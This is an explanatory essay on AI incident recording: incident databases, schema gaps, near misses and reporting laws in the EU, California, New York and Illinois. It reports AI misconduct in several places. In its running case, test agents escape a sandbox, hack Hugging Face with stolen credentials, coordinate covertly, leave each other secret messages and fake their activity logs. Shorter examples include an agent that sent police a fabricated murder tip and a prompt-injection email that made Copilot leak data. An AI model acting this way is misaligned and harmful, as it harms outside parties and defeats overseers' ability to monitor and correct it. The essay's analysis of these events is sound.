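# What AI incident reports, model cards and risk taxonomies cannot record

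## How AI failures are recorded, and four ways a record can fall short

AI incident reports are written records of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that act through software tools and accounts) escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reported that, according to a California official, the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under the state's AI safety law. The AI Incident Database has a public record of the attack, *Incident 1604*, but it gives a single date, which an editor inferred, and includes the agents' coordination only in a free-text note.

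Records like these can help people prevent repeat incidents, spot new risks, check whether safeguards work and price insurance (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Most people who use a record in these ways never see the event, so they depend on what the form allowed the reporter to include.

An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in causing harm. Realised harm is harm that happened to a real party, as opposed to harm shown to be possible, for instance in a laboratory. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one case in the AI Incident Database, an agent under evaluation at the AI developer Anthropic sent Philadelphia police a made-up eyewitness account of an unsolved killing; the police said the email landed in spam and never reached investigators. Some schemas count near misses as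 incidents and others leave them out. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" to mean an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or deployments that could have been involved in an incident. Without it, a count of incidents is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one chatbot has ten recorded incidents among ten million users and another has five among ten thousand. The first has twice as many incidents, but its rate is one per million users, compared with 500 per million for the second.

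### Borrowed from aviation and computer security

Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, when people who tracked AI failures kept personal lists on Google Docs and GitHub. His paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of them, and proposed two models to copy.

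The first was aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a database with fields for location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, alongside a written narrative and, eventually, the findings of an expert investigation. McGregor credits this self-examination with part of an 81-fold fall since 1970 in deaths per passenger mile, a rate that accounts for how much people fly. Aviation's fixed vocabulary also distinguishes an "incident", such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out, from an "accident", such as a cockpit fire that burns them. An aviation incident is therefore close to what AI writers call a near miss, though they often use "incident" to cover both categories.

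The AIID's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list from computer security. CVE numbers every publicly disclosed software flaw so that people can refer to it without confusion, and leaves others to add severity scores and categories. The list had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. The AIID likewise numbers each incident and leaves outside groups to supply the categories.

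The AIID lacks some of the advantages of aviation records. Aircraft fly in a well-defined setting and leave flight logs, while AI systems are used in settings as varied as hiring, policing, medicine and children's video. The AIID also has no investigators with a right to see the evidence, and its editors work mainly from news stories, court filings and company disclosures.

### What a schema contains

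A schema is the set of rules that determines what a record can contain. It has five parts: an entry rule, a unit of counting, fields, permitted values and a rule for missing information. The AIID's rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), covers all five in unusual detail.

When deciding whether to record a case, AIID editors look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints would ordinarily be left out, because inconvenience alone does not count as harm.

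Someone then has to decide what counts as one case. In the AIID, a news article is a "report" and the event behind it has one "incident ID", so the Hugging Face break-in is a single incident with twelve reports. The OECD's monitor has at least four entries for the same break-in. One, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Another, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates it to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. A third, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), includes a second victim, a customer of the firm Modal Labs. A fourth, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), describes how the agents communicated through a shared software repository. A researcher who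 counts entries gets one incident from the AIID and at least four from the OECD, and a reader who opens only one OECD entry may get the wrong date.

An AIID record has fields for who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed, which systems were involved and the date, plus a description of about 500 characters and an optional editor's note. These are enough for many cases, but there is no field for how many agents took part in this incident, how they worked together or how long OpenAI failed to notice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company reconstructed what the attackers did.

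Designers also have to choose between fixed fields and free text. Fixed fields are easy to count, but they record only what the designers foresaw. *AI Incident Collection*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example from banking. A 1970 US law required banks to file a highly structured report on any transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering one. A later amendment added a report on suspicious activity, with free-text fields and categories that officials update as new patterns emerge.

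Fields that do not take free text accept only the values the schema permits. *CSETv0*, an older set of labels for the AI Incident Database, has five options for the severity of harm: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and "unclear/unknown". Annotators chose "unclear/unknown" for 16 incidents and "severe" for six.

When facts are missing, the current AIID guide instead tells editors to avoid routine "Unknown" tags and either name a role that the evidence supports, such as "scammers", or leave the specific name out. For missing dates, it ranks the acceptable substitutes, with an article's publication date as the last resort. These rules are sensible for keeping a database searchable, but under them a reader who finds no developer in a record cannot tell whether the editor searched and found nothing or never searched.

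### Four kinds of instrument

The best-known records are public incident databases. Anyone can send the AIID a published report, which human editors then check and summarise; its incident numbers had reached almost 1,700 by September 2026. McGregor intended it for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) works largely without human editors. It gathers news stories automatically, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated items (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also accepts submissions from the public. Their exact definitions differ, so the same news story can qualify for one but not another.

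Reports required by law have fewer readers, because companies send them to a government office. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Both terms are much narrower than "incident" is in the public databases.

Developers write model cards and system cards about their own products and usually publish the cards when they release the products. A model card is a short statement of a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer account of the testing, risks and safeguards of a released model or product. Customers, researchers and regulators read the cards to learn what the developer tested and expected. The cards can also become part of the other records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*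 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under one proposal, companies would attach them to incident reports.

Risk taxonomies are sets of categories for labelling incidents or risks. Researchers create them, and annotators apply them to cases that others have collected, mostly so that analysts can count and compare the cases. The AIID hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

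### Four ways of falling short

| Shortfall | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded at entry | The case does not meet the schema's definition, so it gets no record. | A pharmacy chatbot recommends a fatal dose, a pharmacist catches it, and the form accepts only injuries. |
| No field | The case gets a record, but the schema has no place for a fact that matters. | Two firms' purchasing agents talk each other into a ruinous contract, and the form has room for one AI system. |
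| Field left empty | The place exists, but nobody fills it in, because the fact is optional or unknown. | A crash report has a box for the car's software version, which the manufacturer has not released. |
| Merged category | Cases that differ in an important way receive the same label. | A lending model trained on biased data and one with a mistyped cut-off both go down as "discrimination". |

Some version of all four shortcomings affected how the Hugging Face break-in was recorded. California's reporting rule did not cover it, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation that studies AI policy. The AIID has no field for coordination among agents, and it lists one of the implicated systems only as an "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model". The OECD's monitor labelled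 the harm "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", labels that would equally fit a deepfake scam against a business.

Some of these shortfalls are easier to notice than others. Anyone who opens a record can see an empty box, but researchers can only spot a merged category by going back to the underlying reports. A case that failed the entry rule is not in the data, so researchers have to learn of it from another source.

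These shortfalls also call for different repairs. A wider definition lets in more cases but makes more work for the companies that file reports and the officials who read them. New fields and finer categories are easy to add to a form, but people still have to fill them in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents in the AIID, of which 214 had labels from one major taxonomy and 188 from another.

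Empty fields are the hardest problem to fix by redesigning the form. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the person filing the report, such as a model's configuration, from facts that are unattainable by anyone, because a company did not keep adequate logs or someone destroyed them. An investigator can help find the unavailable facts, and CSET has proposed an independent agency to do this. Even a compulsory form will have some blanks where logs never existed.

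### When nobody files a report

All four shortfalls arise when somebody has tried to make a record. Often nobody does, and better fields or definitions alone cannot fix that. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the case would have fitted the form if someone had submitted it. If so, the gap is in reporting. In the Hugging Face case, the gap was in California's rule, which did not require a report even though OpenAI had already described the break-in publicly.

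Sometimes the company does not know that its AI has failed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

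Companies that do know about a failure have reasons not to disclose it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, puts legal liability first, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want an honest written account of how a product hurt someone. Many firms instead collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm". McGregor thinks governments have hesitated as well, because collecting data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is politically harder than collecting data on security flaws. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

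Aviation deals with this partly through a culture in which people can report mistakes without expecting punishment. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour needed for learning. As an example of the coverage a mature system can reach, they cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten other systems adding reports to the main one. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and databases built largely from press coverage could not supply one. The AIID's guide warns researchers that a lack of records for a country or an industry is not evidence that no incidents occurred there.

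## What public incident databases let in

Wei and Heim noted that, as of July 2025, the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident. The three best-known public databases each use their own. The AIID's wording below comes from Atherton and McGregor's guide, AIM's from the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and AIAAIC's from a quotation in Sidhu and colleagues' paper.

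| Database | What counts as an incident | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated" | "Issues": alleged harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected |
| OECD AIM | An event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | "Hazards": events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to" a listed harm |
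| AIAAIC | A sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that "becomes public" and has done harm or might do so | Controversies and issues |

The word "alleged" in the AIID's definition lets editors record what a public source claims without deciding whether it is true. The OECD's definition omits the word, so taken literally, it requires someone to establish that the AI system led to the harm. In practice, the OECD also relies on the press and warns users that it does not verify the articles.

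Editors of the AI Incident Database decide whether an AI system was "implicated" in a harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They leave out a case in which a company gathers staff data to train an AI model and then leaks it through poor access controls, because AI had no part in the leak. The AI system does not have to be the main cause, however, and the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", is similarly loose. CSET's labels for the database require a harm that annotators can link directly to an AI system's behaviour, and some of the database's incidents fail that test.

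The OECD also limits which harms count. It counts harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities and the environment, as well as violations of human rights and of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The AIID's short definition looks narrower, but its guide includes psychological, reputational and political harm.

### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with the same cases under each rule.

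| Case | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice | Incident | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public and amounts to an emergency or disruption |
| Researchers show that an AI assistant can leak data, but nobody has exploited the flaw | Issue | Hazard | Probably not an incident; possibly an issue |
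| A supermarket lawfully scans shoppers' faces and some of them object | Usually left out | Left out, unless it counts as a rights violation or a harm to communities | Controversy |
| A care home's AI scheduler skips a resident's medication, and the family settles privately | Left out until a public source exists | Left out until the news covers it | Left out until it becomes public |

Under the AIID's guide, the bank case counts as near harm only if something independent of the AI system, such as the clerk, prevented the harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors would usually not call that near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police seems to qualify, since it ended up in the police's spam folder. Under the OECD's definition, a near miss can only be a hazard, because an incident requires actual harm.

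In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, send out private data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, classed this as "demonstrated" because no source documented harm to a customer. The AI Incident Database would treat such a demonstration as an "issue" until an attacker tried it on a real target. Even a failed attack could then count as near harm.

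Under these rules, a researcher cannot use either database's labels to find only near misses. The AIID counts both a scam that a clerk stopped and one that emptied an account as incidents, and lists the "harmed or nearly harmed" parties in a single field. AIM gives the stopped scam the same label as a laboratory demonstration.

The supermarket case fits AIAAIC best. AIAAIC describes the contents of its spreadsheet as "incidents and controversies", and according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project began in 2019 as a private effort to understand reputational risk. A public row can damage a company's reputation even if the company broke no law. One version of AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), does not mention harm. AIID editors would normally exclude general criticism of a technology, but they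 would record an incident if the supermarket's system led guards to throw out the wrong person.

The care home case meets the AIID's tests for an event, an AI role and harm, but there is no public evidence of it. Editors accept evidence other than news stories, including first-hand social media posts when nothing better exists. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases to AIM, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

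### How sourcing filters cases

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and get it to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report. The definition of an incident matters only at the sixth filter. The losses compound, so if half of all cases survived each of the first five filters, only about 3% would reach the sixth.

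AIM's automatic process starts with Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes only the groups tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe only a potential harm, AIM labels the event a hazard, so the label depends partly on how journalists framed the story. The OECD's page gives two different figures for new records, about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

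AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. After that, a new article about the same event is likely to become a separate record, which may be why the Hugging Face break-in has several.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to find cases in other languages. The database's earliest records came from Google searches, in which the compilers opened promising links from the first three pages of results. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both the AIID and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media.

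These methods produce very different totals. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in AIAAIC as of September 2024. AIM's automatic process also lets in duplicates and articles about general trends, so its larger total does not mean that it has found six times as many failures as the AIID.

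Public incident databases are most likely to include cases that are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The researchers describe this skew but do not measure it across the databases.

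Their case study of chatbots and self-harm does give some idea of its size. They looked for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Two of the 2025 records described problems affecting many people, but counting everyone those records might cover brought the year's total to at most about 110,000. The researchers estimated from OpenAI's published figures that there were actually about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

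The records are also misleading about the trend. Conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third. Someone who saw only the sixfold rise in matching AIID records might conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

Kumar and colleagues measured a different kind of skew in their own catalogue. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent took an action, 24% involved realised harm. One website was the first source for 75 of those records, none of which involved harm. Without those 75, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it is 40%. The researchers therefore warn against using their figures to estimate how often agents fail.

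### Near misses in aviation and AI

Aviation regulators collect near misses because an event that hurt nobody can still reveal a danger. The US regulator, the FAA, keeps a database of events that fall below the official threshold for an accident. The FAA gives the example of a bird that hits an aircraft without doing serious damage. Engineers can use such reports when they set design standards, and airports can use them to decide where to discourage birds from nesting.

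Aviation reporting rules also avoid some arguments about how close an event came to disaster. The UK government's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident* lists events a crew can observe, such as running off the side of a runway or having so little fuel that the pilot would need to declare an emergency. It also includes the failure of more than one system in a required set of backups, even if the aircraft lands safely. Under the AIID's near-harm rule, by contrast, editors would probably not record a case in which two of a chatbot's three safety filters failed and the third blocked a dangerous answer, because a built-in safeguard had contained the problem.

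Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. The public databases contain some, but not many. In an older set of labels covering 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 15 as near misses and 41 as harm, and could not classify the other 44.

### Should databases admit everything?

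Those 44 unclear cases are a good reason not to simply widen the rules. If annotators often cannot tell a near miss from a harm, they will probably find it even harder to tell a near miss from an ordinary software fault. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against setting the threshold so low that every defect counts as an incident.

Editors' time is also limited. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk on the AIID's first eight years, its founder, McGregor, describes the database's 6,173 reports as "6,173 debates" and warns that misuse is "approaching an infinity". By 2022, when the AIID created the "issue" label, it already had a backlog of reports that described risks but no actual event, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022).

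Broad entry rules can also make the cases a researcher needs hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

Supporters of wider collection can answer that good labels deal with much of this noise. Kumar and colleagues include demonstrations as well as real failures, but record separately whether anyone was harmed and how the event came to light. Of their 487 records, 285 are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. The labels let someone studying harm exclude the demonstrations and still keep them available for someone designing a security test.

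Lists like aviation's could also address the boundary problem. A form could name observable events, such as an agent deleting files without permission, so that editors would not have to judge how close each one came to disaster. McGregor also favours many specialised databases that share their data, which would mean no single team had to review everything.

The objection about labour is harder to answer. People checked every record in the agent catalogue, but AIM has about 30 times as many records and depends on language models to sort them. Even with unlimited editing, the databases would lack most near misses, because the evidence is in companies' private logs. A journalist might hear about the bank clerk who stopped a scam, but probably not about an agent whose operator cancelled a bad payment.

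To get reports of that kind, aviation relies on insiders who do not expect punishment. The ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists trust and confidentiality among the essentials of a voluntary reporting system. NASA runs one such system for US aviation and warns, as Kumar and colleagues note, that voluntary reports cannot show how often events happen. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot recommends that SAFE, an AI incident reporting system, keep reports confidential by default but publish the lessons.

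## What the law requires developers to report

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to report certain failures to the government. Each law lists the outcomes that trigger a report, and developers don't have to report anything else.

The deadlines in the table run from the time a company learns of an incident. They come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the law firm act legal's summary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

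| Law | Deadline for the first report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other harms | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other harms | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
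| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

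- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, so developers do not have to report a near miss or a hazard. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

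In its draft guidance, the Commission tries to define the terms more precisely for high-risk systems. Its test of causation, which is close to the AI Incident Database's, is whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers. The Commission would exclude harm from users' own unexpected errors.

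The word "irreversible" excludes many infrastructure failures. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated water, records that nobody can restore and a power substation that would take years to replace. A city-wide power cut that engineers fixed overnight would probably not qualify, although a death during it could still trigger a report.

The Commission would require reports only of fundamental rights breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", although the Act does not require a breach to be serious. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. On the Commission's interpretation, developers would probably not have to report a case in which one applicant lost a job to a biased system.

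For property, the Commission looks for damage that costs more than 5% of the purchase price and leaves the item unusable for its purpose. For a €20,000 delivery robot, that means more than €1,000 of damage that leaves it unable to deliver. The test suits physical objects better than data, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original usable.

### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The system's provider must report an incident to the national authority where it happened. An employer or bank that uses the system must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not have all the facts by the deadline, it can file an incomplete report and add to it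 later. The provider must also investigate, and inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Nobody has to file these reports under Article 73 yet. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to begin in August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed it through a package of amendments, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The package cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

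Even after those dates, Article 73 reports will omit many of the worst outcomes. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The Commission would apply a similar limit to AI in banking and in electricity, gas and water supply. AI built into cars and aircraft is outside Article 73 altogether. A researcher counting deaths involving medical AI in Europe will therefore have to look in the medical device regulators' files.

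Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not delay it. The AI Office gained powers to enforce it a year later, in line with the timeline in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

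The definition of a serious incident fits Article 55 awkwardly, because it refers to AI systems and a model is only one component of a system. The Commission directs developers to its own guidelines and to the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, although Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches.

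After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the documents for at least five years. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories also have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

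The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to reassess their safety measures (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Their final report on a serious incident also includes any patterns connected with it, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss through a report on a later serious incident, but a near miss alone does not require an incident report.

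### US states and China

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
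- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Popular summaries often give only part of this threshold. For example, Fortune (2026) leaves out injuries and MultiState (2025) leaves out deaths. Only the deception clause can require a report when nobody has been harmed.

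The public will not see the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The state could use these summaries as a warning about models that are not yet on sale. But they describe a company's view of its risks, and the company could leave out a particular failure. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm.

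New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give companies less time to report an incident than California does but, according to Fischer and Presta, use "essentially the same definition" of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known case of an AI agent escaping its test environment has clearly met that definition. The two new laws will therefore speed up reports without requiring many more of them.

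Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal purposes. These rules set no minimum level of injury or damage, so they can apply to much more ordinary events than the EU or California rules. But they apply to services offered to the public in China, and would not obviously cover an agent that attacked another company during a private test.

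### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and confined them to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

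METR, a research non-profit, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

The next table applies each clause in the California and EU definitions to these facts.

| Clause | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
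| SB 53: unauthorised access to model weights | No. There was no death or injury, and no report that anyone took a frontier model's weights. |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
| SB 53: loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or suffered an injury. |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguably. The agents faked logs, but the state would also need to find a materially increased catastrophic risk. |
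| AI Act: death or serious harm to health | No. |
| AI Act: disruption of critical infrastructure | No. There was no report of irreversible disruption. |
| AI Act: breach of fundamental rights obligations | Only if the agents took personal data or otherwise broke rules that protect people's rights. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether they had taken customer data. |
| AI Act: serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not. There was no report of destroyed equipment or lasting damage. |

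Under the loss-of-control clause, whether California requires a report depends heavily on the outcome. If the agents' escape had injured one person, OpenAI would have had to report it.

KQED and Mission Local also treat the evaluation setting as a reason that SB 53 did not apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations is part of its deception clause and covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. It is harder to determine whether the faked logs showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents without their usual safeguards reveal little about the risk from its products. But the agents interfered with the records that people would use to detect a more dangerous escape.

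At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that, in the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the hack. METR had not yet published its findings. The office has since told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach in which an AI company plays a part.

The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no frontier company's models had reached the law's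 reporting thresholds when it passed.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt the report was required, because the attack does not seem to have caused any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

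A second objection is that the AI Act exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned whether the Act could cover incidents that happened during tests. The exemption may not settle the matter for OpenAI, however. The company said that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released, and the argument that a model is still in research is weaker once customers can use it.

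In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue instead that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the rule may not cover future ones. *Recital 115*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, supports a duty to report incidents during testing, because it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". That duty would still require a serious incident, so the recital answers the objection about research but not the one about harm.

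The Code of Practice addresses both objections more directly, because it covers a model's whole life and sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, according to Hennis, so it had a strong reason to report even if Article 3(49) did not clearly require it. A developer that had not signed could more easily have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

After the incident was reported, the AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. Anthropic had disclosed a separate case in which its model attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the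 Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

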